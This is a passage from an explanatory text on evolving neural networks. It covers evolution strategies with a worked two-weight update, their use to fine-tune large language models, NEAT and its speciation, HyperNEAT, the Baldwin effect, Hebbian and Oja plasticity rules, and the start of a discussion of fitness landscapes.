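   new weights = old weights + (α / (*n*σ)) × (*F*₁ε₁ + *F*₂ε₂ + … + *F*ₙεₙ)

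5. Discard the perturbed networks and return to step 2.

A perturbation with a high score moves the weights further towards itself than one with a low score. On average, the sum of these moves points in the direction that most quickly raises the average fitness of the networks scattered around the current one. This average changes gradually even if a single network's score jumps between a win and a loss.

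Most implementations adjust the scores first. Mirrored sampling tests every perturbation twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted from them. If both networks score 500, their contributions correctly cancel, because adding the perturbation worked no better than subtracting it.

Rank-based scoring limits the influence of extreme results. The program sorts the scores and replaces each with a number that depends only on its rank, for example in equal steps from −0.5 for the worst to +0.5 for the best. A freak score of a million then has no more influence than any other first place, but a narrow win also counts as much as a huge one.

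### One update by hand

Take a network with two weights, both currently 0, and let the fitness be −(*w*₁ − 1)² − (*w*₂ + 1)². The best possible weights are (1, −1), where the fitness is 0. At (0, 0) it is −2. To keep the arithmetic simple, use one mirrored pair along each axis instead of random perturbations, with σ = 0.1:

| Perturbation | Weights tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | −1.81 |
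| (−1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | −2.21 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) | −2.21 |
| (0, −1) | (0, −0.1) | −1.81 |

Multiplying each perturbation by its score and adding the results gives (0.40, −0.40). With four tests, *n*σ is 0.4, and dividing by it gives a gradient estimate of (1, −1). With a step size of 0.5, the new weights are (0.5, −0.5) and the fitness rises from −2 to −0.5.

The true gradient at (0, 0) is (2, −2), so the estimate has the right direction but half the right length. Each pair gave the correct slope for the weight it changed, 2 for the first and −2 for the second, but gave zero for the other weight. Averaging (2, 0) with (0, −2) therefore gives (1, −1).

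Gaussian perturbations don't have this problem on average, because they change every weight at once and the square of each change averages 1, compared with only one half in the example. Perturbations of length √2 along the axes would have given exactly (2, −2). The halving does little harm in practice, since doubling the step size corrects it.

The example also shows why raw scores need adjusting. Without the two negative perturbations, the same formula gives about (−9, −11), which would move the first weight the wrong way. Both scores are negative, so the update pushes the weights away from both perturbations, including the better one. Subtracting the average score of −2.01 first would fix this and give (1, −1) from only two tests.

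An ordinary evolution strategy perturbs every weight by a similar amount. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also learns which combinations of changes tend to work. If good candidates usually have a higher first weight and a lower second one, it draws more perturbations of that kind. It stores this information in a table with an entry for every pair of weights. The table has 5,050 different entries for a network of 100 weights and 500 billion for a network of a million, so the full method suits only small problems. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, mention two earlier attempts to use CMA-ES on language models, one of which adjusted 325 weights and the other at most 1,600.

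### The price of more weights

Two pairs of tests were enough to measure two slopes. A larger network has more slopes to measure, and testing a random perturbation shows only their combined effect.

Suppose that fitness near the current weights is a plain slope. Rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along the first one, and call its length *G*. A mirrored pair with perturbation ε then measures the slope exactly as *G*ε₁, where ε₁ is the first number in ε. The pair's estimate of the gradient is this number multiplied by the whole list ε:

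- The first entry of the estimate is *G*ε₁². It averages *G*, which is correct, and its variance is 2*G*².
- Each of the other *d* − 1 entries is *G*ε₁ multiplied by another random number. It averages zero, which is also correct, but its variance is *G*².

The variances add up to (*d* + 1)*G*², and averaging *n* independent pairs divides this by *n*. Relative to the squared length of the gradient, the expected squared error is therefore (*d* + 1)/*n*. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, prove a more general form of this result. The number of pairs needed grows in proportion to the number of weights:

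| Weights | Pairs for an error as long as the gradient | Pairs for an error a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 10,100 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 million | about 100 million |

Each pair takes two fitness evaluations, and the search has to start again after every update. Backpropagation calculates the whole gradient with about as much computation as running the network a few times.

A poor estimate of the gradient can still be useful, because the search can take small steps and let the errors partly cancel, but small steps make the search slow. If fitness curves equally in every direction and the step size is the best possible, an update improves fitness by 1/(1 + (*d* + 1)/*n*) times as much as it would with the exact gradient, where *d* is the number of weights and *n* is the number of pairs. With 100 pairs, that fraction is about half for a network of 100 weights and one ten-thousandth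 for a network of a million.

Turing pointed out the underlying problem in 1950. He wrote that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed their number. He pictured a child who has to guess the words of a poem and gets a blow for every wrong guess. A win or a loss gives a search at most one bit of information. The 40-kilobyte network of 10,000 weights has 320,000 bits to set, so even if many settings work equally well, each result provides very little of the information the search needs.

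### From millions of weights to billions

For years, these demands limited evolution to fairly small networks. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to use an evolution strategy on deep networks, which have many layers. The strategy performed about as well as reinforcement learning on simulated control tasks and Atari games, though Qiu and colleagues note that it needed more experience. It was also easy to spread over many computers, because each computer can recreate the others' perturbations from their random seeds, so they only have to exchange scores.

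In the same year, *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such et al.) applied a genetic algorithm without crossover to networks of up to about four million weights, with encouraging results. Most researchers assumed that evolution could not train much larger networks.

Qiu and colleagues challenged that assumption in September 2025 by evolving every weight in language models with up to 8 billion weights. They were fine-tuning the models, which means adjusting an already trained network to do better at a particular task. The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3, it can reach 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

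The evolution strategy used only 30 perturbations per update. It had neither mirrored sampling nor rank-based scores, but it subtracted the average score from each score and divided the result by the standard deviation. The rival methods were PPO and GRPO. The latter is a kind of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, using the better of two GRPO settings:

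| Language model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
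| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All the methods had the same number of practice attempts. The comparison favored reinforcement learning in one respect, because the team tuned reinforcement learning's settings separately for each model but used one set of settings for evolution.

Evolution's lead has been smaller in other studies. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, independently fine-tuned a model of 4 billion weights, also with 30 perturbations per update. Evolution raised its Countdown accuracy from 20.5% to 78.6%, and GRPO raised it to 74.5%. Evolution also led by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points on mathematics, chemistry and reading questions, but it fell well behind on chemistry with a third as many updates. Cognizant's *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026), a progress report from the company where most of Qiu's team works, describes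 the method as competitive with PPO and GRPO on mathematics. Evolution therefore seems to be a serious alternative for fine-tuning, but the largest gaps in the first experiment are probably not typical.

Testing many perturbations of such a large model is awkward, because each one normally contains as many random numbers as the model has weights. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, reduced this number with a method called EGGROLL. Most of a language model's weights are in large tables. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an ordinary evolution strategy draws nearly 17 million random numbers. EGGROLL in its simplest form draws one for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in all, and changes each weight in proportion to the product of its row's number and its column's number. With large populations, this made training models with billions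 of weights about a hundred times faster.

Kaya and Hashemi calculated that making perturbations from so few numbers increases the expected squared error of the estimates by only 0.098%, for a table of this size and a locally linear fitness. They also improved the method by dropping mirrored pairs and comparing each score with the average of the others. Every test can then try a new perturbation, which roughly halves the squared error for the same number of tests. A model of 14 billion weights solved 79.1% of a set of school mathematics problems when trained with the new version, and 71.2% when trained with EGGROLL for the same running time.

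### Why thirty perturbations are enough for fine-tuning

For 7 billion weights and 30 perturbations, the error formula gives a squared error of more than 200 million, the square root of which is about 15,000. Dailey and colleagues reach the same figure for the method that Qiu's team used. An update moves the weights about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as it does towards better performance.

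Hoy and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how far the weights moved. If the movement were pure random drift, the squared distance after *T* updates would be α²*Td*/*n*. With their step size of 0.00075, 100 updates, 4 billion weights and 30 perturbations, the formula predicts a distance of about 87. They measured 87.28. GRPO moved the weights a distance of only 1.00 and reached almost the same accuracy. The formula for the error is therefore right, but it doesn't explain why such a large error does so little damage.

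One likely answer is that most of the movement has almost no effect on the task. In the formula for the gain from one update, *d* is the number of directions in which fitness curves. If fitness curves in only a few hundred directions, movement in the others doesn't change fitness, and *d* is a few hundred instead of 7 billion. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* that fine-tuning is like this, and that the number of important directions doesn't grow in proportion to the model's size.

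They did not measure the curvature directly, but earlier work gives the idea some support. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta found that adjusting a small number of suitably chosen combinations of weights can work as well as adjusting all the weights freely.

If this explanation is right, a larger population should help only until the remaining error is harmless. Dailey and colleagues tested this on a model of 7 billion weights learning to solve small Sudoku puzzles. The improvement from each update levelled off at around 30 perturbations. Kaya and Hashemi's results also support the explanation. When they halved the squared error without allowing extra updates, they found no clear difference in 13 of 14 comparisons. The large gains came from using the saved time to make more updates.

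For long stretches of the Sudoku experiment, all 30 perturbed models did worse than the current one, which would have stopped a genetic algorithm. The current model still kept improving. Random perturbations of billions of weights all have almost the same length, so moving away from a good position lowers every perturbed model's score by about the same amount. Subtracting the average score removes this shared loss, and the remaining differences indicate which directions are better.

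Smaller perturbations sometimes beat the current model, but training with them went worse because tiny irregularities in the scores hid the useful differences. Moving a short distance towards the best of the 30 perturbations also worked, though not as well as combining all 30.

An update does not always need thirty perturbations. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved several language models with only two per update, after they stopped dividing the scores by their standard deviation. With two different scores, that division always produces +1 and −1, so a trivial difference has as much influence as a large one. Cho and Han do not claim that two perturbations are enough in general.

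The random drift can also harm performance. After Hoy and colleagues used evolution to train their model on four tasks in turn, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%. With GRPO, it rose slightly to 78.3%. Changes to the weights that don't affect performance on Countdown can still affect performance on chemistry or history. Even on a single task, Liang and colleagues found that performance often rose and then declined as the drift built up.

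### What fine-tuning starts with

Evolution can fine-tune a very large network, but that network has already learned almost everything it needs. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random perturbations to the weights of trained language models and found many that improved performance on a given task. These perturbations were more common in larger models, and common enough that random guessing could fine-tune them effectively. A perturbation that helped with one task often made the model worse at others.

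The finding does not hold for every model. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 18 models on the same kind of school mathematics problems. It tried 300 perturbations at each of several strengths, then retested the best 20 on new problems. Only 12 of the models had at least one perturbation that still helped. On average, a fifth of the retested perturbations still helped, so many of the first successes were probably luck.

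The search also gets little information from the scores. The Sudoku run by Dailey and colleagues had 500 updates with 30 scores each, or 15,000 scores, which take up 30 kilobytes at a generous two bytes per score. The random perturbations contain nothing about Sudoku, and anyone with the original model, the seeds and the scores could rebuild the final model exactly. So everything the search learned about the task fits into 30 kilobytes, while the model's 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. The model's knowledge of language, numbers and how to follow instructions came from its earlier training by gradient descent.

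A language model with random weights would produce gibberish when given a Countdown problem, and so would its perturbed copies. If they all score zero, the update has no direction to follow. The smallest Qwen model started at only 0.1%, which shows that evolution can work from a very low score, but that model could already read the question and write arithmetic.

Evolution strategies can also train networks from random weights. Dailey and colleagues trained a network of 60,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits with only 16 perturbations per update, so small populations can work even without earlier training. Sarkar and colleagues trained a recurrent language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576, and found that this kind of training, unlike fine-tuning, needs large populations.

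Their model predicted text with an average error of 3.40 bits per byte, slightly better than the 3.58 of a different kind of network they trained by backpropagation. Guessing evenly among all possible bytes would give 8, and large language models get below 1, so both networks were poor at the task. They trained the second network with plain gradient descent, which usually works less well for such networks than the more elaborate versions most developers use.

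These results show that evolution can build some ability from scratch when people supply labelled images or text and every small improvement raises the score. In a simulated world without such data, the first useful behaviours may be too rare to show up in the scores.

The number of weights is not the main obstacle for small networks. With 10,000 weights and 1,000 mirrored pairs, an update improves fitness about an eleventh as much as it would with the exact gradient, even if the curvature of fitness is the same in every direction. If each test takes a hundredth of a second, the 2,000 tests needed for an update take 20 seconds on one processor. But neither a genetic algorithm nor an evolution strategy of this kind can add a connection that the experimenter left out.

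## Evolving the wiring and the ability to learn

An experimenter who fixes a network's shape in advance has to guess how many units the task needs. With too few, no set of weights will solve the task, and with too many, the search has to adjust more weights than necessary. Evolution can also choose the number of units if mutations change the wiring along with the weights. However, networks with different wiring are hard to cross, and a new connection often hurts performance before it improves it.

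### Why crossing two good networks can spoil both

The genotype of the light-seeking robot lists hidden unit A first and B second, but the order is arbitrary. A second robot whose genotype lists B first steers in exactly the same way. Suppose these two robots have two children, and each child takes its first hidden unit from one parent and its second from the other, along with each unit's weights. One child gets two copies of A, and the other gets two copies of B.

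Both children steer badly. When the lamp is on the left and the sensors read 0.8 and 0.3, both parents turn left (−0.61), but the child with two Bs turns right (+0.31). It turns right whenever the left reading is less than four times the right one. The child with two As turns left too often. At readings of 0.5 and 0.6, the parents correctly turn right (+0.39), while this child turns left (−0.34).

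Researchers call this the competing conventions problem. A genotype can list *n* hidden units in *n*! orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), or 3,628,800 orders for ten units. Parents that share a recent ancestor usually have the same order, so the problem is worst when they are unrelated. It also gets worse when the wiring evolves, because two genotypes may then differ in length, and the seventh number in one may not correspond to the seventh in the other. Some researchers gave up crossover for this reason and relied on mutation alone.

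### NEAT step by step

Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, proposed a method called NEAT that keeps track of where each connection came from. A NEAT genotype lists the network's units and connections. The entry for a connection is a gene, which gives the two units that the connection joins, its weight, whether it is switched on, and an identifying number. The search then works like this:

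1. Start with networks that have no hidden units, so that every input connects directly to every output.
2. Test each network and record its fitness.
3. Group similar genotypes into species.
4. Decide how many offspring each species gets, and remove its worst members.
5. Breed the offspring, mostly within species, by crossover and mutation.
6. Replace the old population and return to step 2.

Most mutations change weights, but two kinds change the wiring. One adds a connection with a random weight between two unconnected units. The other puts a new unit in the middle of an existing connection. It switches the old connection off, gives the connection into the new unit a weight of 1, and gives the connection out of it the old weight. The network then behaves almost as before, differing only by the effect of the new unit's squashing function.

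Every new gene gets the next number from a counter that the whole population shares. Stanley and Miikkulainen call this number an innovation number, and offspring inherit it unchanged. Suppose the robots start with gene 1 (left sensor to steering) and gene 2 (right sensor to steering). A mutation in one robot inserts a unit into the first connection, which creates genes 3 and 4. A mutation in another robot inserts a unit into the second connection, which creates genes 5 and 6. If the same mutation occurs in two robots in the same generation, the new genes get the same numbers in both.

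Crossover can now line up genes by number. Where both parents have a gene, the child takes either version at random. It takes the unmatched genes from the fitter parent, so unless the parents tie, crossover only mixes the two parents' weights within the fitter parent's wiring and never adds a connection that parent lacked.

The same numbers measure how different two genotypes are:

δ = *c*₁*E*/*N* + *c*₂*D*/*N* + *c*₃*W*

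*E* is the number of excess genes, which have higher numbers than any gene in the other genotype. *D* is the number of other unmatched genes, called disjoint genes, and *W* is the average difference in weight between matching genes. *N* is the number of genes in the larger genotype, but the program can set it to 1 when both have fewer than 20. The experimenter chooses the three coefficients. Stanley and Miikkulainen usually set *c*₁ and *c*₂ to 1 and *c*₃ to 0.4, and put two genotypes in different species if δ was above 3.

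The two robots each have two genes that the other lacks. Genes 5 and 6 are excess, and genes 3 and 4 are disjoint. If their matching weights differ by 0.5 on average, δ = 2 + 2 + 0.2 = 4.2, so they belong to different species. But a robot that has just gained its first hidden unit differs from its parent by only two genes, so it stays in the parent's species unless their weights are also very different. This delays the protection. In the run that Stanley and Miikkulainen illustrate, the whole population was a single species for the first few generations.

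NEAT protects new wiring through fitness sharing within species. It divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species, then gives each species offspring in proportion to the sum of the results, which equals the species' average fitness. Suppose 145 networks average 50 points and a new species of five averages 40. In a population of 150, the large species gets about 83 offspring and the small one about 67. This gives evolution time to adjust the new networks' weights, even though the established networks still score higher.

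### NEAT on the pole-balancing test

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on a simulated cart carrying two hinged poles, one a metre long and the other ten centimetres. The network pushes the cart left or right and has to keep both poles up for 100,000 time steps, about half an hour. In the easier version, its inputs include the speeds of the cart and the poles. In the harder one it gets only positions and angles, so it needs a recurrent network that can work out the speeds from what it sensed a moment earlier. The table gives the average number of fitness evaluations before each method found a solution:

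| Method | What evolves | With speeds | Without speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary programming | Weights | 307,200 | |
| Conventional neuroevolution | Weights | 80,000 | |
| SANE | Weights | 12,600 | |
| ESP | Weights | 3,800 | 169,466 |
| Cellular Encoding | Weights and wiring | | 840,000 |
| NEAT | Weights and wiring | 3,600 | 33,184 |

SANE and ESP evolve hidden units separately and assemble them into networks of a fixed shape. On the easier task, NEAT's lead over ESP was not statistically significant, but NEAT's solutions had at most four hidden units, while the fixed networks had ten. On the harder task, NEAT was about five times faster than ESP, mostly because ESP got stuck and restarted about four times per solution, while NEAT never had to restart. Without the restarts, the two worked at similar speeds.

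Stanley and Miikkulainen also removed parts of NEAT to see which ones mattered on the easier task. The full version needed 3,600 evaluations. Removing crossover raised this to 5,557, so crossover helped, but less than the other parts did. Starting from random wiring instead of minimal networks raised it to 23,033. Removing species raised it to 25,600, and a quarter of the runs failed. But the version without species also had to start from random wiring, because new wiring could not survive without species. It should therefore be compared with the random-wiring version, which failed in 5% of runs. This comparison suggests that species mainly made the search more reliable.

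When NEAT's networks started with ten hidden units and could not add more, 80% of runs failed. This is weaker evidence against fixed wiring than it seems, because ESP solved the same task quickly with ten hidden units. NEAT's settings may have suited a growing network better than a fixed one.

Methods for evolving networks with fixed wiring also kept improving. Gomez, Schmidhuber and Miikkulainen (2008), in *Accelerated Neural Evolution through Cooperatively Coevolved Synapses*, kept a separate pool of candidate values for every weight. Each generation, their program shuffled the pools so that a useful value in a bad network could move to a different network instead of being lost. They reported that this was significantly more efficient on hard pole-balancing tasks than the methods they compared it with. NEAT's most lasting advantage may be that nobody has to choose the number of hidden units.

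### How much wiring can do by itself

NEAT changes wiring and weights together, so its results don't show how much of a skill comes from the wiring. In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) separated the two by giving every connection in a network the same weight. They tested each network with several values of this weight between −2 and 2, and favoured networks with high average scores and few connections. Mutations could add a unit, add a connection or change the function that a unit applies to its summed input.

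One task was the two-legged walker, which counts as solved at 300 points. An evolved network with 210 connections averaged 51 points when all its connections shared a random weight and 261 when they shared the best weight. A conventional network with 2,804 weights scored −107 with a random shared weight and −35 with the best one. Once Gaier and Ha tuned every weight separately, the evolved network scored 332 and the conventional one 347.

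So wiring can encode a large part of a skill, although the choice of functions also contributes. The name "weight agnostic" is a little misleading, because the evolved network worked with almost any weight, but only when all its connections shared that weight. When each connection got its own random weight, the network's score fell to −46.

### Short genotypes for large networks

NEAT uses a direct encoding, in which the genotype lists every connection. An indirect encoding instead gives a rule for making the connections, as the human genome has to do for the brain.

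One such rule is a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, a small network that turns coordinates into a pattern. HyperNEAT, which Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci described in 2009, places the units of a large network at points on a grid. For each possible connection, it feeds the coordinates of the two ends into the CPPN and uses the output as the weight, leaving out connections with weights close to zero. NEAT evolves the CPPN, whose units can use functions such as a bell curve or a sine wave. A bell curve of the distance between two units can make strong connections between neighbours and weak or missing ones elsewhere, while a sine wave can make a repeating pattern.

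The genotype stays the same size however large the grid is. In one experiment, a CPPN evolved on a visual task with an 11 × 11 grid of inputs and another of outputs, which allows 14,641 connections. Without further evolution, the same CPPN then produced a working network for two 55 × 55 grids, with about 9 million possible connections. A mutation can also change a whole pattern at once, for example by strengthening the connections on both sides of a symmetrical body.

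The drawback is that exceptions to a pattern are hard to describe. The CPPN needs extra structure to produce even one connection that breaks the pattern, and changing that structure may disturb thousands of others. Clune and colleagues found in 2011 that HyperNEAT's advantage shrank as problems became less regular. Lin and Chen (2026), in *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*, mention later studies in which HyperNEAT did poorly on some large problems, such as Atari games, and on tasks where the right action changes abruptly from one situation to the next.

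Other indirect encodings imitate growth. In Cellular Encoding, one of the methods compared with NEAT on the pole-balancing task, the genotype is a program of cell divisions that turns one cell into a network. It took 840,000 evaluations to solve the task, which shows that a compact genotype does not guarantee a quick search.

In *MorphoNAS*, Glybovets and Medvid (2025) also start from one cell but give it simulated chemicals that spread across a grid. The genotype sets how fast the chemicals spread and how much of each makes a cell divide, become a neuron or grow a connection. One genotype of about 50 numbers grew a network of 31 neurons and 87 connections.

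As a test, Glybovets and Medvid searched for genotypes that would grow networks with given numbers of neurons, connections, and neurons without incoming connections. They made 20 runs for each of 20 targets. For most targets nearly every run succeeded, but for a dense network of 30 neurons and 232 connections only five of the 20 did. A direct encoding could have specified such a network immediately. Matching three totals is also much easier than producing a particular wiring diagram, so even the successful runs provide little evidence of how precisely the method can control what it grows.

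### How learning can guide evolution

A genotype can also specify only part of a network's behaviour and let the rest be learned. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning can influence evolution even if offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. Individuals that can learn a useful skill survive more often, and selection then favours those born closer to having it. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

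In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) demonstrated the title's claim with a very simple simulation. A network has 20 possible connections, each either present or absent, and only one of the 1,048,576 combinations is useful. All the others are equally worthless, even those with 19 of the 20 connections right. A search by mutation and selection alone therefore can't favor combinations that are closer to the good one, and a population of 1,000 random combinations has only about one chance in a thousand of containing it.

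Hinton and Nowlan let each gene take a third value, "undecided". In the first generation, on average, half of an individual's genes were undecided, a quarter were "present" and a quarter were "absent". During its life, each of the 1,000 individuals could make up to 1,000 random guesses at its undecided connections, stopping if it found the good combination. Its fitness was 1 + 19*n*/1,000, where *n* is the number of guesses it had left. An individual born with the good combination scored 20, and one that never found it scored 1.

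The chance that at least one individual in the first generation finds the combination now rises to about 43%. Selection can then favor gradual improvement, because individuals with fewer undecided connections score higher on average if their decided genes are all right. An individual with ten undecided connections scores about 7.9, because it often runs out of guesses, while one with five scores about 19.4. In the simulation, wrong genes soon became rare and right ones spread, although no individual passed on anything it had learned. Many genes stayed undecided, which fits the formula, since going from five undecided connections to none adds only about 0.6 points.

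The simulation shows that learning can turn a lone spike in the fitness landscape into a hill, but not that learning saves computation. A thousand individuals with a thousand guesses each can make a million guesses in one generation, which is about as many as a program would need to try every combination. Learning helps when a guess during life uses far fewer resources than producing and testing another individual, which is often true of animals but not necessarily of simulated ones. Hinton and Nowlan's learners could also recognise the right answer as soon as they found it, and many real tasks have no such signal.

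### Rules that change the weights

Plasticity gives a network a more useful way to learn than random guessing. The simplest rule is named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. If *x* is the activity of the unit at the start of a connection and *y* is the activity of the unit at its end, the weight changes by

Δ*w* = *ηxy*

where η (the Greek letter eta) is a learning rate. With *x* = 0.8, *y* = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the weight rises by 0.04. Each connection needs only information available at its two ends, so the network doesn't have to calculate a gradient.

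Hebb's rule strengthens whatever the network already does, whether or not it helps. A common remedy is to multiply the change by the reward *r*, so that a bad outcome reverses it. Another problem is that a stronger weight makes the receiving unit more active, which strengthens the weight further. Oja's rule prevents this by subtracting a term that grows with the weight:

Δ*w* = *ηry*(*x* − *yw*)

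Suppose a unit has one input, fixed at 1, and outputs its weight. With a constant reward of 1, Hebb's rule makes the weight grow exponentially, while Oja's rule brings a positive weight to 1 and holds it there.

According to Lin and Chen, an early study by Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen in 2003 concluded that evolving recurrent networks with fixed weights worked better than evolving plasticity rules. A recurrent network can adapt through its loops even if its weights stay fixed. Lin and Chen point out that the plasticity rules in that study did not use reward.

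Their own experiment added reward-based plasticity to NEAT. They tried Hebb's rule, Oja's rule and a third called BCM, in which a unit's activity has to pass a moving threshold before its connections strengthen. Each search ran for 500 generations with up to 300 networks, and they repeated every setting with 30 random seeds. The table gives the average of the best scores in the final generation:

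| Task | NEAT | With Hebb's rule | With Oja's rule | With BCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 312 | 323 | 324 | 324 |
| One-legged hopper | 2,680 | 2,820 | 2,901 | 2,984 |
| Two-legged walker | 150 | 233 | 227 | 217 |

All the improvements were statistically significant. On a fourth task, balancing a single pole on a cart (CartPole), every method got the maximum score. Lin and Chen also compared the methods with two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and SAC, allowing each 10 million time steps. NEAT, with or without plasticity, did better on CartPole and the spacecraft, but reinforcement learning did better on the hopper and the walker.

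The advantage over ordinary NEAT is probably smaller than the table suggests. Lin and Chen chose the best of 16 settings for each plasticity rule but the best of only four for NEAT, and they used the same 30 seeds to choose the settings and to compare the results. Each score came from a single attempt, so the best of 300 scores was partly luck. Ordinary NEAT was also a weak baseline on the walker, where it scored lower than the 195 reached by a version that Lin and Chen describe as NEAT without weight mutation.

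It is also unclear how much evolution itself gained from the learning. In the main experiments, the program copied learned weights back into the genotype, so offspring inherited them, unlike in the Baldwin effect. Lin and Chen found similar results when the program discarded the learned weights, and concluded that the benefit came mainly from adapting during each attempt.

The paper's title refers to a proof that the method's average shortfall, compared with the best fixed choice of wiring and weights, shrinks towards zero over many rounds. The proof assumes a fixed list of possible wirings, all scored in every round, and a plasticity rule that changes the weights in a helpful direction. It leaves out NEAT's species and its mutations of the wiring, so it gives little indication of whether the actual search will succeed. It is also harder to prove anything about a finished agent's behaviour,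 because its weights keep changing while it acts.

### Growth that doesn't improve the score

A method that can add units may keep adding them after they stop being useful. The fitness function doesn't penalize the extra units unless it includes network size.

Glybovets and Medvid ran MorphoNAS 100 times on CartPole, and in 89 of those runs the successful controller had 100 neurons, the most that would fit on the grid. They then multiplied fitness by a factor that stayed at 1 for up to 50 connections and fell slowly towards 0.8 for larger networks. With this mild penalty, 78% of runs produced controllers with eight neurons or fewer, and 39% produced controllers with only six, the minimum for a task with four inputs and two outputs.

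However, the large controllers did not grow over many generations. In 94 of the 100 runs without a penalty, the first random population already contained a perfect controller, so the method must have been likely to produce large networks. CartPole is also so easy that over 3% of networks with random weights could solve it in earlier work that Glybovets and Medvid cite. The result shows that selection for small size works, but not that evolution makes networks larger.

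*Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2025) provides better evidence of growth. Its agents searched a grid for food, using colour to tell edible items from poisonous ones. An attempt lasted 100 steps and had one to four seasons, each with different colours. NEAT evolved the wiring, the starting weights and the settings for learning. Each agent then trained with PPO for 1,000 attempts before being scored, and its offspring did not inherit the learned weights.

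In half the experiments, every agent used the same amount of energy per step. In the other half, energy use rose in proportion to the network's size, measured as the number of connections plus non-input units. Each of the eight combinations of energy rule and number of seasons had 20 runs of 400 generations.

Without a penalty for size, networks grew in all four environments. With a penalty, they ended up smaller in all four, and the amount of food they collected did not differ significantly. With only 20 runs per condition, a small loss could have gone unnoticed, but most of the extra size clearly did little to help networks collect food. Some of the growth may have come from mutation rather than selection, because mutations often added units but could not delete them directly. Some networks shrank over the generations when fitness depended on finding food, but networks in extra runs with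 random fitness did not.

Seasons made a difference only when larger networks were penalised. In that case, networks in the four-season environment ended up smaller than those in environments with one or two seasons. This goes against the idea that changing conditions favour large brains because large brains help animals adapt. Heesom-Green and colleagues suggest that the agents found less food when the colours kept changing, and so could not support large networks.

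Yet some birds that live in changeable places have relatively large brains. In a follow-up experiment, *Big Brains and Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2026) tested whether such brains could have evolved in a more stable environment. This time, larger brains always carried a penalty. The agents learned by a reward-based form of Hebb's rule, and each connection's learning rate also evolved. Some populations lived with four seasons from the start. Others evolved with one season first, then moved to four, either suddenly or in stages.

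Populations that moved suddenly evolved larger networks than those that had always lived with four seasons. When the new colours were unpredictable, populations that moved in stages also evolved larger networks, and both groups found more food than the populations that had never lived in a stable environment. When the colours followed a fixed pattern, the earlier stability made no significant difference to performance.

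Heesom-Green and colleagues see this as support for the view that large brains evolve in stable places and later help animals to settle in changeable ones. But the successful populations had also spent their early generations on an easier version of the task, which could have given them better wiring or learning rates. To find out whether network size itself helped, researchers would have to compare large and small networks that had evolved through the same sequence of environments.

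## Why evolutionary runs stop improving

Evolving a network's wiring and its ability to learn gives the search more kinds of networks to try, but the search can still get stuck. Evolutionary runs tend to improve quickly at first and then stop, often long before any agent does the task well. Whether a longer run helps depends on what is holding the search back.

### Fitness as a landscape

Researchers picture the problem as a fitness landscape. Every possible genotype is a point on a map, and its fitness is the height of the ground there. If a network has two weights, one sets the east-west position and the other the north-south position. A mutation is a short step in a random direction, and selection keeps the steps that lead uphill. In the earlier two-weight evolution strategy example, the landscape is a single smooth hill with its top at (1, −1), so a search that keeps going uphill will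 reach the top from anywhere.

The fitness landscape of a network with 10,000 weights has 10,000 directions instead of two, so nobody can draw it. But the experimenter partly determines its shape by choosing the fitness function. For the same robots on the same task, one scoring rule can produce a smooth hill and another a plain or a maze of ridges.

### Four ways to get stuck

In a flat region, every candidate gets the same score. Suppose the light-seeking robot gets one point for touching the lamp and none otherwise, and the lamp is in the next room. If all 100 robots fail, selection picks 20 of them at random. If one network in a million could reach the lamp, a run of 20,000 fitness evaluations would have about a 2% chance of testing one. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem, because selection can't start to work until some candidate partly succeeds.

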